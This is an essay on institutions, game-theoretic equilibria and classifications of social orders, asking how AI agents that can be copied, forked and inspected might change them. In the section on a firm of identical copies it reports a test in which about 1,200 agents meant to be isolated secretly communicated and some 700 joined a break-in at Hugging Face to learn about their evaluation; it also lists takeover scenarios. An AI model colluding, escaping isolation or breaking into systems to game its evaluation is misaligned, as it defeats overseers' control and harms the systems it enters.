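# Forms of Social Organisation and Equilibrium in a World with Advanced AI

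## Institutions, equilibria and what advanced AI changes

A form of social organisation is a lasting pattern in the way many agents divide work, resources and authority among themselves. Markets, firms, states and treaties are the forms most people now live under, and each consists of institutions. An institution, such as property, marriage, the courts or money, is a set of rules and expectations about who may do what, who owes what to whom, and what happens after a breach. Economists and political scientists have long studied why some institutions last and others collapse, but nearly all their evidence comes from humans. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, point out that the human record contains many observations but amounts to one case, because all the participants had much the same capacities.

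AI agents (AI systems that pursue goals over many steps and can deal with people and other agents) have different capacities. The call for a May 2026 meeting in Berkeley, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, sets out the questions of which assumptions about civilisation artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human cognitive work) will break, and what good stable states might follow. The word "equilibria" in its title comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

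### Rules and equilibria

The definition of institutions that economists quote most often comes from Douglass North's *Institutions* (1991), which describes them as "humanly devised constraints" on political, economic and social life. These constraints can be formal, such as constitutions, laws and property rights, or informal, such as taboos, customs and codes of conduct. On this view, an institution is like the rules of a game, which determine who may play, which moves each player can make and what results from those moves.

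The difficulty is enforcement. In his Nobel lecture North counted enforcement as part of an institution, but economists in his tradition mostly treat it as a cost and ignore the enforcers' motives. Greif and Kingston's (2011) survey, *Institutions*, gives the example of Massachusetts highways, where the legal speed limit is 65 miles per hour. Police there sometimes stop cars doing 85 but never cars doing 68. Saying that everybody follows an "informal rule" of about 75 names this behaviour without explaining it.

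Other scholars start from behaviour. A Nash equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no participant gains by changing course alone. Americans drive on the right because each expects the others to do so and wants to avoid a crash. A legislature could order women to drive on the right and men on the left, but nobody would have a reason to obey. The political scientist Randall Calvert, whom Greif and Kingston quote, held that institutions are simply "certain parts of certain kinds of equilibria". Greif's own definition is wider, covering the beliefs, norms and expectations that together produce regular conduct. Each person takes these as given, although everyone's conduct jointly creates them. *Endogenizing institutions and institutional changes* (Aoki, 2007) emphasises common knowledge, meaning that people know the self-sustaining features of their dealings and know that the others know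 them.

*Laws and Authority* (Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite, 2016) argues that a new law changes nobody's physical options and has its effect by coordinating what people expect of one another. If tax officials, judges and jailers all behaved as though a 12.27 per cent income tax existed, people would pay it even if no legislature had voted for it. The paper also gives historical examples of law and behaviour diverging. Californians went on applying Mexican law long after the United States had taken the territory, and shops in Connecticut openly sold contraceptives while a statute forbade it.

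The people who make the rules are also players. *The Rules of the Game* (Shepsle, 2016) describes how the United States Senate could change its rules without following the procedure they set. Ending debate on a rule change takes two-thirds of the senators voting. But at the start of a new Congress, a majority leader could announce that the old rules had lapsed, and a simple majority could then back that ruling and delete the two-thirds requirement.

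Hindriks and Guala (2014), in *Institutions, rules, and equilibria*, join the two views by treating institutions as "rules-in-equilibrium", meaning rules that people can state and also have reason to follow. Hodgson (2015), in *On defining institutions*, objected that defining a class of things is a different task from analysing how its members work. That seems right, and it suggests using rules to describe an arrangement and equilibrium to test whether it would last. The test matters more with unfamiliar kinds of agents, because no one has past experience to show that they usually keep such rules.

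### A game with a good and a bad equilibrium

In the stag hunt, a game that goes back to a remark by Rousseau, the same players can settle into either of two patterns. Two hunters each choose whether to hunt a stag or a hare, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001), with Hunter A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
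| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A hunter who switches alone drops from 4 to 3 if both were hunting stag, and from 3 to 0 if both were hunting hare, so both patterns are Nash equilibria. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving both hunters from hare to stag is a Pareto improvement, since each gains 1, but neither can bring it about alone. Equilibrium selection is the problem of which equilibrium the players end up in, and why.

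In this game, the best choice depends on how much each hunter trusts the other. If A thinks B will hunt stag with probability *p*, stag yields 4*p* on average and hare a certain 3, so A should hunt stag only if *p* is above three-quarters. A hunter who thinks the chance is only half will choose hare. Cooperation is harder in larger groups. David Hume remarked that two neighbours may agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. If one absentee ruins the hunt and the hunters decide independently, a hunter with nine partners should hunt stag only if each partner is at least about 97 per cent likely to do the same. With 999 partners, the figure rises to 99.97 per cent.

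A shared expectation can be enough to change what players do. In *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, Myerson imagines strangers with name tags sitting in a circle, each of whom writes down one name. If all the names match, everybody gets $100 and the person named gets $200; otherwise nobody gets anything. Someone walks in, puts a crown on one player's head and leaves. The crown changes no payoff, but once each player expects the others to write the wearer's name, writing it is the best choice. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a cue a focal point. It works only if it points to an equilibrium. If players instead earned $100 each time anyone wrote their own name, they would all write their own, regardless of the crown. In the stag hunt, a public announcement is enough to get both hunters to hunt stag if it raises each one's confidence that the other will do so above three-quarters.

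A rule with a penalty changes the payoffs too. If hare hunters pay a fine of *f*, hare yields 3 − *f*, and the confidence that a stag hunter needs falls to (3 − *f*)/4. A fine of 1 lowers it to a half. With a fine above 3, stag is the better choice even for someone certain of hunting alone. But somebody has to collect the fine, and by the argument of Mailath and colleagues, the threat counts only if collecting it is itself part of an equilibrium in the larger game.

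Skyrms reports that in models of whole populations, where agents meet at random and gradually shift to whichever strategy does best, a population of hare hunters keeps hunting hare. Rare mistakes can switch it to stag hunting, but they can also switch it back, and in the long run it hunts hare almost all the time. The result changes if agents can choose their partners. In a model that Skyrms built with Robin Pemantle, stag hunters learn to seek each other out, do well, and attract imitators, as long as agents change partners faster than they change strategies.

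### Repetition and the folk theorem

Most important interactions are repeated, which makes many more equilibria possible. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In Skyrms's version, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 2. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the game is played once.

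Now suppose that after each round there is a 60 per cent chance of another. Two players who cooperate until the other defects, and then always defect, can each expect a total of 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5. A constant defector who meets such a player gets 4 in the first round and 2 in every later round, for an expected total of 7, so cooperation is now an equilibrium. Constant defection is still an equilibrium too, because a player facing a constant defector can expect 5 by always defecting but only 4 by cooperating first. Repetition has turned the dilemma into a stag hunt, with the same problem of trust.

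The general result is the folk theorem for repeated games. Every player has a floor, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds well. According to the theorem, any feasible outcome that gives every player more than this floor can be an equilibrium of a game without a fixed end, if the players are patient enough. They keep to the agreed pattern, and if one of them strays, the others hold that player down to the floor. A patient player does not stray, because a long punishment would outweigh the gain from one good round. The players also have to notice and remember who strayed.

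Punishing can hurt the punishers, who might then prefer not to do it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that in two-player games the folk theorem holds even if every threat has to be worth carrying out. In their proof, players punish for a set number of rounds and then return to the earlier pattern of play, and anyone who fails to punish is punished in turn. For larger groups, they needed a further condition on the payoffs that lets the group reward its punishers. Cooperation can also fail if the players know which round is last. In the prisoner's dilemma, nobody has a reason to cooperate in the final round, so nobody has a reason to in the round before, and so on back to the first, though a slight doubt about the other player's rationality may be enough to restore cooperation.

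The theorem covers exploitative arrangements as well as fair ones, including those that leave one party with nearly everything and the rest slightly above their floors. Theory alone can therefore rule out some arrangements but will rarely narrow the possibilities to one, so we also have to look at history, experiments and simulations.

### What AI agents can do that people cannot

Seven capacities separate AI agents from the people for whom present institutions grew up. Agents already have some of them.

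| Capacity | Assumption it removes | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | Skill is slow to acquire and belongs to one person, with one account and one reputation | Present: whoever holds a model's files can run as many copies as the hardware allows |
| Forking and merging | A party to an agreement remains one party | Forking is present; copies can pool results, but pooling all they have learned is harder |
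| Decision procedures open to inspection | Intentions are private, so promises need courts, collateral or reputation behind them | Partial: developers can read a model's numbers and test its behaviour, but cannot fully predict its choices |
| Speed | Courts, regulators and voters can keep pace with what they oversee | Present for much work done on computers |
| Cheap communication | Bargaining among thousands costs more than it yields | Present for exchanging messages; whether to believe them is a separate problem |
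| No fixed lifespan | Owners and office-holders die, so wealth and power change hands | Partial: files last, but developers retire models and many agents keep little memory between tasks |
| Replacing human labour | Owners and rulers need people to work, fight and pay taxes | Partial: many computer tasks, far less physical work |

Gurney and Morstatter observe that an ordinary service contract is based on the assumption that the same lasting person has the skill, owes the duty, does the work, bears the liability and collects the payment. When AI agents can be copied, all of these can be separated. A copy may have the skill but no account, and the agent that does the work may exist for only one task.

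How far this goes is in dispute. The forum essay *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* argues that money, prices, contracts and property are workarounds for minds that cannot share their contents, and that AI systems able to fork, merge and exchange what they have learned would not need them. Commenters replied that copies that go on learning separately may become incompatible, and that a context window, the text a model can take into account at once, eventually fills up. Gurney and Morstatter note that computing power, time and access remain scarce even when agents can be copied. Agents with different principals (the people or bodies they act for) will want these resources for different ends. The essay's argument is plausible within a single system with a single goal, but systems with rival goals would still need a way to divide scarce resources.

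Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) report in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that an agent can already split in two, or start copies of itself, give them subtasks and recombine the results. This is well short of merging minds. Their conclusion is nearly the opposite of the essay's. They expect many agents rather than one, and want institutions built on roles, just as a courtroom works regardless of who the judge is.

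Inspection could be the most important of the seven. Greif and Kingston report Daron Acemoglu's explanation of why bad institutions persist even when changing them would yield enough to compensate every loser. The powerful cannot credibly promise not to use their power later, and the others cannot credibly promise to compensate them once they have given it up. Agents that could verify each other's decision procedures might make such promises believable. Program equilibrium formalises this idea by having players submit programs that read one another. Current methods fall short of this kind of verification. One commenter on the essay asked how AIs would verify commitments, and expected fraud among agents to grow with their abilities.

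Cheap communication helps less than one might hope, for a similar reason. It lowers transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. But Greif and Kingston trace most of these costs to conflicting interests and hidden information, which faster messages don't remove.

Under the folk theorem, more arrangements, good and bad, become stable as the parties become more patient, meaning that they give more weight to future rounds. Speed and long life both make agents more patient in this sense. Someone who values next year's income at 95 per cent of this year's, and who deals with a partner once a day, values tomorrow's round at about 99.99 per cent of today's. Agents that interact many times a second discount the next round even less. An executor that vanishes after one task has no future dealings to lose, so it can be held to its word only through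 whoever owns or launched it.

### Four separate questions

An arrangement is coherent if its rules can all hold at once. It can be implemented if the available agents have the capacities it requires. It is stable if they would keep following it, and good if it does well by a stated standard. An arrangement can have some of these properties without the others, and mistaking one for another causes much confusion. Gurney and Morstatter draw similar distinctions, and their simulation addresses the first two properties. Sixteen providers and sixteen exact copies of their route-planning skill served eight customers, who posted 64 tasks. One set of rules made each copy a new supplier. Another treated the copies as capacity that the original owner licensed out, and a third made each copy a successor that took over its source's commitments but not its money. The technical work, including completion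 times, was identical in all three runs, but the number of economic participants was 40, 24 and 40 respectively. So all three arrangements are coherent and can run. Gurney and Morstatter state that the simulation has no bearing on incentives or equilibrium, so whether the arrangements are stable remains open.

Stability also requires more than a Nash equilibrium at one moment. According to Greif, an institution lasts only if events keep confirming the beliefs behind it, its results do not weaken it over time, and newcomers learn it. The last condition should be easier to meet with copied agents, for bad institutions as well as good ones, because a copy already has its source's expectations, whereas people have to teach each generation.

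Stable arrangements can be very bad. During the Second World War the United States imprisoned Japanese Americans and took their property despite a constitutional guarantee, and the courts, including the Supreme Court, allowed it. Mailath and colleagues describe this as equilibrium behaviour. The Pareto standard doesn't settle what is good either, because it ranks one outcome above another only when the change leaves nobody worse off. In Myerson's circle, every choice of name is equally efficient, but the players still have reason to care who gets the crown, because that player collects an extra $100.

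## How economists and political theorists classify social orders

Economists usually classify social orders by how people allocate goods and work, while political theorists usually classify them by who rules and what restrains the rulers.

### How goods change hands and who controls whom

*The Great Transformation* (Polanyi, 1944) describes three ways a society can produce and distribute goods when nobody works for gain. Under reciprocity, people give and expect something back eventually, though not always from the same person. In the Trobriand Islands of Melanesia, for example, a man gave the best of his crop to his sister's family, and his own wife and children benefited from the same custom. Under redistribution, goods go to a central authority, such as a chief, temple or king, which stores them and hands them out. Under householding, a closed group produces for its own use. Polanyi later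 replaced householding with market exchange, and Kassner's *Economic process as institutionalization of values* lists the resulting three forms.

Each form needs its own social structure. Reciprocity works best where groups come in pairs, as in the Trobriand Islands, where each coastal village gave fish to a partner village inland and received breadfruit. Redistribution needs a centre, and exchange needs markets that set prices. Economies without markets can still be elaborate. In the Kula trade, islanders carried shell armbands one way around a ring of islands and necklaces the other way. A circuit could take ten years, and nobody kept records or made a profit. Polanyi also held that markets played no important part in economic life until the end of the Middle Ages. Later historians have disputed this, but the classification doesn't depend on it.

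The political scientist Robert Dahl and the economist Charles Lindblom objected to choosing between whole systems, such as capitalism and socialism. Their 1953 book, *Politics, Economics, and Welfare*, divided social life into four processes according to who controls whom. Dahl's *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale* (1984) restates them briefly. Hierarchy is control by leaders, polyarchy is control of leaders by everyone else, and bargaining is control among leaders. In the price system, leaders both control and are controlled. Managers decide what to sell, but customers can go elsewhere.

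One organisation can contain all four. A public hospital may buy drugs at market prices and run its wards by hierarchy, while the elected ministers above it bargain with the doctors' union. Dahl later described polyarchy as a set of seven institutions, including nearly universal suffrage, fair elections and the freedom to form opposition parties. By his count in 1984, about 40 of the world's roughly 160 nominally independent countries had them.

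### Why some exchanges leave the market

Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, argued that whether a firm makes something itself or buys it depends mainly on asset specificity, which is how much value an investment loses if its owner has to put it to another use. A press that stamps doors for one model of car is worth little to any other customer. Many suppliers may bid for the contract, but once the winner has built the press, buyer and supplier depend on each other. Their contract cannot cover every possible event, and when something unforeseen happens, each can hold out for better terms. If one company makes both the doors and the car, a manager can settle the dispute.

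Williamson's two extreme types are the market and the hierarchy. In a market, each party keeps what it earns, so incentives are strong. Neither party can give the other orders, and disputes go to court. In a hierarchy, incentives are weaker, managers give orders, and the firm has the final say in its internal disputes. *Comparative Economic Organization* (Williamson, 1991) added the hybrid, which covers arrangements such as franchises and long-term contracts. The parties to a hybrid remain separate businesses but coordinate more closely than they would in a market.

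Transaction cost economics predicts that trade involving general-purpose assets will stay in the market, while trade involving highly specific assets will move inside firms. Williamson reports that researchers had run more than 800 empirical tests by 2006, and that the results broadly supported the theory. He also warns that anyone can invent a transaction cost to explain an arrangement after the fact. Such a cost explains something only if it would have been lower under another arrangement.

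Ouchi (1980), in *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans*, classifies organisations by how hard it is to measure each person's contribution and how far people's goals conflict. If contributions are easy to measure, a market works even among people with opposed goals. The 10,000 workers in a steel mill could in principle sell their services to one another, but nobody could measure how much value each had added to the steel. A bureaucracy works when contributions are moderately hard to measure and goals conflict moderately, because supervisors judge the work against rules that the workers accept as legitimate.

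Ouchi expected clans, groups whose members want the same things, to form where contributions are too entangled even for supervisors to judge. The Japanese firms he described hired inexperienced workers, trained them to adopt the company's goals, and set their pay by things that are easy to check, such as length of service and number of dependants. Clan members can judge one another's work from long acquaintance, but they could not prove their judgements to an auditor, so a clan has little defence against a member who exploits it. Ouchi speculated that control becomes ceremonial in groups whose members have conflicting goals and whose output nobody can measure, and gave school systems as an example.

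### Commons that their users govern

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied resources that fit neither the market nor the state well. She sorted goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and by how hard it is to keep people out. A common-pool resource, such as a fishery or an irrigation system, has both features. Standard theory predicted that its users would ruin it unless someone outside imposed rules. Ostrom and her colleagues collected cases from around the world and found that many communities had sustained such resources for long periods.

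She first looked for specific rules that led to success, but the rules varied too much from place to place. She then looked for broader features that long-lived systems shared and failed ones lacked. Her eight design principles, in their revised form, are:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more bear more of the cost.
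3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users, and they check both the resource and what people take from it.
5. Penalties start very low and rise for repeat offenders.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply close to home.
7. The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, users organise in layers, with small groups inside larger ones.

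Of more than 100 studies of these principles covered by a later review, two-thirds supported them. In Nepal, farmer-run irrigation systems delivered water more evenly, produced more rice and stayed in better repair than government-run ones. Such comparisons cannot fully separate the effect of the rules from that of the communities that chose them, but experiments gave similar results. When Ostrom's team had groups of eight people share a simulated resource, the groups overused it. Letting them talk face to face raised their earnings, even though nobody could enforce a promise. Groups that also chose to adopt their own system of fines earned the most, at 90 per cent of the maximum after paying the fines. In a related experiment in Colombia, villagers who faced an official harvesting limit and a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection took more than villagers who had no limit but could talk to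 one another.

### The institutional possibility frontier

Most of these schemes describe types without measuring the losses each type causes. *The New Comparative Economics* (Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, 2003) compares institutions by two kinds of loss. Disorder is the harm that private parties do through theft, fraud, broken agreements or monopoly pricing. Dictatorship is the harm that the state and its officials do, for example by seizing property or helping favoured firms keep out competitors. Bribery adds to disorder when a factory owner pays an inspector to overlook a real danger, and to dictatorship when an official invents a rule in order to collect bribes.

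The frontier is a curve on a graph with losses from dictatorship on the horizontal axis and losses from disorder on the vertical axis, both measured in the same units. For each level of loss from dictatorship, the curve shows the smallest loss from disorder that the society can achieve. It slopes downwards because a stronger state can suppress more disorder, and it usually flattens out because each further increase in power suppresses less. The best point on the curve has the smallest total loss. There, one more unit of loss from dictatorship would reduce the loss from disorder by exactly one unit. Points with the same total loss lie on a line sloping down at 45 degrees, and the best point is where the lowest such line touches the curve.

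Djankov and colleagues place four ways of controlling business along this curve, in order of increasing state power: private ordering, lawsuits, regulation and state ownership. Under private ordering, reputation and trade associations keep people honest without public officials. Suppose a country wants to stop companies from lying to people who buy their shares. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

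| Strategy | Loss from dictatorship | Loss from disorder | Total | Total with cheaper surveillance | Total with cheaper private enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private ordering | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | **22** |
| Lawsuits | 8 | 26 | **34** | 34 | 26 |
| Regulation | 20 | 16 | 36 | **28** | 36 |
| State ownership | 45 | 12 | 57 | 50 | 57 |

At first, lawsuits are the best choice. Moving from private ordering to lawsuits adds 8 to dictatorship and takes 24 off disorder, but moving on to regulation adds another 12 to dictatorship and takes only 10 more off disorder.

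Suppose surveillance becomes cheaper and inspectors catch more fraud. Disorder falls from 16 to 8 under regulation and from 12 to 5 under state ownership. The right-hand part of the curve drops, and regulation becomes the best choice, with a total loss of 28. But officials can use the same surveillance against critics or business rivals. If such misuse adds more than 6 to the loss from dictatorship under regulation, lawsuits are best again.

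Cheaper private enforcement lowers the left-hand part of the curve instead. If investors can check any company's record instantly and take complaints to a cheap private arbitrator, disorder might fall from 50 to 22 under private ordering and from 26 to 18 under lawsuits. Private ordering would then become the best choice. Both changes make the society better off, but one shifts the best choice towards more state power and the other towards less.

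Djankov and colleagues use the frontier to interpret history. In the United States after the Civil War, railways and other large firms could hire better lawyers than the people they injured, and sometimes bribed judges. Lawsuits no longer controlled disorder well, and between 1887 and 1917 the country turned to regulatory agencies. After communism, Russia moved the other way along its frontier, to less dictatorship and much more disorder. How close the frontier lies to the origin also matters. Djankov and colleagues think Sweden could do tolerably well with almost any mix, while property in Albania would remain insecure even with the best one.

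These cases illustrate the framework but don't really test it, because nobody measured the curves. A policy can also increase both losses, as price controls do when they lead to queues, bribery and political favours. Countries often end up away from their best point, for example because a colonial power imposed its own laws on them. The total loss doesn't show who bears it. A ruler who keeps what the state seizes may prefer a point far to the right of the best one.

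### Who rules and what restrains them

Aristotle, in the third book of the *Politics*, asked how many people rule and whose good they serve.

| Rulers | For the common good | For the rulers' own good |
|---|---|---|
| One | Kingship | Tyranny |
| A few | Aristocracy | Oligarchy |
| Many | Polity | Democracy |

Aristotle used "democracy" to mean rule by the poor in their own interest, and he classed it among the bad forms of government. Inoue notes in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* that most political theorists today reject that classification. Aristotle distinguished oligarchy from democracy more by wealth than by numbers. He defined oligarchy as rule by the rich, who are few almost everywhere, and thought it would still be oligarchy if they were many.

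In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the international relations scholar Kenneth Waltz classified political systems as either hierarchic or anarchic, and insisted that these two types were enough. A system is hierarchic if someone above its members has the right to command them, and anarchic if nobody does. Anarchy in this sense can be peaceful, but each state has to provide for its own security.

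Daniel Deudney disagreed and proposed a third type, negarchy, in which the units restrain one another so that none can dominate the rest and none has to rely on itself alone. Unlike a balance of power between rival states, a negarchy works through shared institutions. His main example was the United States between 1787 and 1861. The states had given up the right to act as fully independent powers but kept their own militias and much of their authority, and the constitution divided the powers of the central government. This order lasted about seventy years and ended in civil war, so it is stronger evidence that a negarchy can exist than that one can survive a deep conflict among its members.

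In *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast asked why people who could fight for power choose not to. In a limited-access order, powerful groups share out privileges such as land, offices and monopolies and keep everyone else from competing for them. Each group keeps the peace because it would lose its privileges in a war. In an open-access order, anyone who meets the same impersonal conditions can start a company or a political party. The government controls the armed forces, and competition makes it hard for any group to keep its privileges for long.

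In this account, most societies since farming began have had limited access. Reform is risky in such societies because abolishing a monopoly may also remove its owner's reason not to fight. The three scholars thought a society could open up safely only after its elites had accepted the rule of law among themselves, created organisations that outlive their members and brought the armed forces under political control.

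### A hard case: a firm of identical copies

A company could run ten thousand copies of one AI model to write software, with one copy assigning the tasks. The company would own the computers and sell the results.

In Williamson's scheme this is a hierarchy, but one of the usual reasons for having one mostly no longer applies. Human employees become hard to replace as they learn how a particular firm works, which gives them and the firm leverage over each other. If the company can save what one copy has learned and load it into another, no single copy has that leverage. The company may instead depend on the model's developer. If its software works with only one model, it can face the same trouble as a carmaker with only one supplier of doors.

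In Ouchi's terms, the copies look like a clan because they start with the same dispositions and their contributions may be hard to tell apart. But identical training does not guarantee compatible goals. If each copy tries to get the best score on its own task, the copies will compete for computing time. They may also agree with one another but disagree with the company. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate and began dividing up tasks. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out about the evaluation system. These agents cooperated somewhat like a clan, but they pursued aims that their developer had not given them.

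Clan members also rely on one another's judgement. As Törnberg notes, agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is little evidence that they are right.

Ostrom's principles seem to apply to the copies' shared computing time. But the company can cut off any copy at will, so this is a common-pool resource only if the company leaves the copies to manage it. Even then, a quota for each user fails if users can create more users. Penalties are also weak against replaceable agents, which have little reputation to protect. Törnberg therefore proposes holding their operators responsible and keeping records of what each agent did.

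The remaining schemes run into other difficulties:

| Question | Where the firm belongs | Where the answer fails |
|---|---|---|
| How do goods change hands? | Redistribution inside, exchange with customers | Giving a copy computing time may be no more a form of sharing than giving a machine electricity |
| Who controls whom? | Hierarchy | Any copy could take over the job of assigning tasks, so leaders and followers differ only in role |
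| Which mix of disorder and dictatorship costs least? | Private ordering, as long as no public body intervenes | The total depends on whether harm to the copies counts as a loss |
| Does anyone stand above the members? | Hierarchy; negarchy if the copies restrained one another | A flaw that all the copies share could disable every check at once |
| Who may form organisations? | Open access if anyone can rent the model, limited access if a few developers decide | The theory explains peace by what armed groups would lose in a war, and the copies may have nothing to lose |

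Aristotle's scheme fails here because it starts by counting rulers, and the copies can be counted in two ways. While the owner is in charge, one person rules. If the copies took over, there would be one ruler if we count models and ten thousand if we count running programs. Inoue treats a dominant AI system, or the organisation that controls it, as rule by one. Törnberg's proposal would also treat the company as a single party in deciding who pays for damage. But if the copies' goals drift apart as they learn, counting them as one would hide the conflicts that a classification of governments should describe.

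## Classifications made for a world with advanced AI

Writers on AI have made their own classifications, most of which sort whole futures rather than single organisations. Any such scheme should place every possible future in exactly one category.

### One, few or many powers

The best-known classification is by the number of powers at the top. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes this agency as able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of the world under it. The agency can be of any kind, such as a world parliament or a single AI system, if it is powerful enough. A multipolar world has several independent agencies at that level.

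This division has no place for a world that nobody runs because civilisation has collapsed. There are also borderline cases. Suppose three countries with powerful AI systems sign a treaty and set up a joint inspectorate. The world is multipolar if each country can still leave and build what it likes, and a singleton if the inspectorate can stop them. But leaving might become a little harder every year, with no particular date marking the change from one to the other.

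"Multipolar" also covers very different worlds. In the talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), about how human values might survive among many competing AIs, the AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguishes an oligopoly of a few AI systems from a world with an enormous number of them. Game theory suits the oligopoly, because each system has to anticipate what particular rivals will do. With millions of agents, the economics of large markets and the theory of evolution are more useful, because a single agent hardly affects the rest. Millidge treats the difference as a matter of degree, with no fixed number of systems separating the two cases.

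Inoue also works with three scenarios, and applies Aristotle's question of whose good the rulers serve to each of them.

| Scenario | Who rules | If it goes well | If it goes badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | One | Kingship | Tyranny, or an existential catastrophe |
| Multipolar | A few | Aristocracy | Oligarchy |
| Ecosystem | Many | Polity | Mob rule |

The ecosystem scenario comes from Japanese researchers on AI alignment and describes a network of AI systems, people and companies that depend on one another. Inoue thinks a multipolar world would probably become an oligarchy, because competition would push each power to put its own interests first. Preventing this would take something like a much stronger version of the nuclear non-proliferation treaties. Inoue is more hopeful about the ecosystem because the network's collapse would frustrate the AI systems' own goals, which would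 give them a reason to maintain it. But each member can want the network to survive and still prefer to leave its upkeep to the others, like Hume's thousand neighbours with their meadow. Inoue lists this danger among the routes to mob rule, yet still calls the good outcome theoretically robust.

Inoue also holds that nearly all conceivable situations fall into these three scenarios. But the first two differ in the number of powers, while the third also depends on how much its members need one another. Five AI powers that relied on one another for chips and electricity would be both few and interdependent, and a million agents fighting over the same resources would hardly be an ecosystem in Inoue's sense.

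### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible futures in the book *Life 3.0*, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each in a sentence or two. Several involve a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The twelve futures can be grouped by who holds power.

| Who holds power | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| One AI, with humans still alive | Benevolent Dictator (the AI openly runs society), Protector God (it secretly promotes human happiness), Gatekeeper (it acts only to prevent another superintelligence), Zookeeper (it keeps some humans like zoo animals) |
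| AI, after humans have gone | Conquerors (the AI gets rid of humans), Descendants (humans accept AIs as their heirs) |
| Humans | Enslaved God (humans confine a superintelligence and use it), 1984 (a surveillance state bans some AI research), Reversion (society gives up modern technology) |
| Many parties | Libertarian Utopia (property rights keep the peace), Egalitarian Utopia (nobody owns property and everyone has a guaranteed income) |
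| Nobody | Self-destruction (humans die out before building a superintelligence) |

Some of these scenarios can be true together. The Gatekeeper blocks rival superintelligences and otherwise interferes as little as it can, which leaves open who governs everything else. The people under it could live in the Egalitarian Utopia, which Conn describes as a society of humans, cyborgs and uploads (human minds running on computers), without mentioning a superintelligence. The Protector God hides so well that many people doubt it exists, so they might well believe they were living in one of the other scenarios.

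None of the twelve scenarios has several countries or companies using powerful AI systems to hold one another in check. This is a large gap, because such an arrangement would be the most direct continuation of present politics. Superintelligences coexist only in the Libertarian Utopia, where property rights keep them at peace.

A longer list can still leave out possible futures. *60+ Possible Futures*, a forum post, asks readers to send in any that are missing. Its compiler promises to add those that do not largely overlap with existing entries and seem to have at least a 0.01 per cent chance of happening. Even if all the entries were mutually exclusive, as many as 10,000 could meet that threshold. A scheme is certain to cover every possible future only if it is built on yes-or-no questions that apply to all of them.

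### Abundance, equality and the boundary between economies

In *Four Futures*, the sociologist Peter Frase (2011) assumes an economy that no longer needs human labour and classifies possible societies by whether resources are abundant and whether people share them as equals.

| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| **Abundance** | Communism: machines make whatever people want | Rentism: owners of patents and copyrights charge for the use of designs |
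| **Scarcity** | Socialism: everyone has a right to use a certain amount of energy and materials | Exterminism: the rich wall themselves off from people whose work they no longer need, and may finally kill them |

Under rentism, a machine could make a cup of tea at almost no cost, but the owner of the design would charge a fee each time. People without jobs could not pay for long. The owners as a group would gain from a tax that gave their customers money to spend, but each would rather the others paid it. Frase sees similar instability on the way to exterminism. If the rich buy off the poor, the poor may demand more, and if the rich hide behind walls, they have to fear that the walls will fail. So Frase's scheme includes arrangements that might not last, and placing a society in one of its cells does not show that the society is in equilibrium.

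Frase concedes that both questions are matters of degree. He also calls "egalitarian" something of a misnomer for the communist future, where people would still compete for reputation, but success in a field such as music would not bring political influence. In the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung interview *We Can Be Certain That Capitalism Will End*, he described the four futures as exaggerations of existing tendencies. One country can therefore show several of them at once, with expensive software licences in one place and gated communities in another.

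The two questions are not fully independent either. Most people under rentism would experience scarcity, but the licences would cause it. Abundance might also be temporary if AI agents could copy themselves until they had used up the available energy. The larger omission in Frase's scheme is AI agents that own property or govern, since humans rule in all four futures and machines are their tools. The scheme also does not distinguish rule by one power from rule by several.

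*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) applies a different pair of questions to sets of markets in which AI agents trade with one another, which it calls "sandbox economies". The first is whether the economy is intentional, meaning that somebody designed it, or emergent, meaning that it grew up as people adopted agents. The second is how permeable it is, meaning how much events inside it affect the human economy and vice versa.

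Suppose two people's AI assistants are trying to book the same holiday flat, and one gives way in return for payment in a currency that only agents use. If people can freely exchange that currency for dollars, the market is permeable, and a crash in the agents' market can quickly spread to people's savings. Limits on the exchange would contain some of the damage. Tomašev and colleagues cite the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading probably set off a sudden collapse in share prices.

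The extreme corners of this grid are less useful than the middle. As Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, an emergent economy with a fully permeable boundary is AI agents taking part in the human economy, while a fully sealed one would be useless. The answers to the two questions also tend to go together. An economy that nobody planned will probably stay open, because closing the boundary requires several actors to cooperate. Some separation could still arise by itself if people and AI agents found it hard to do business with each other.

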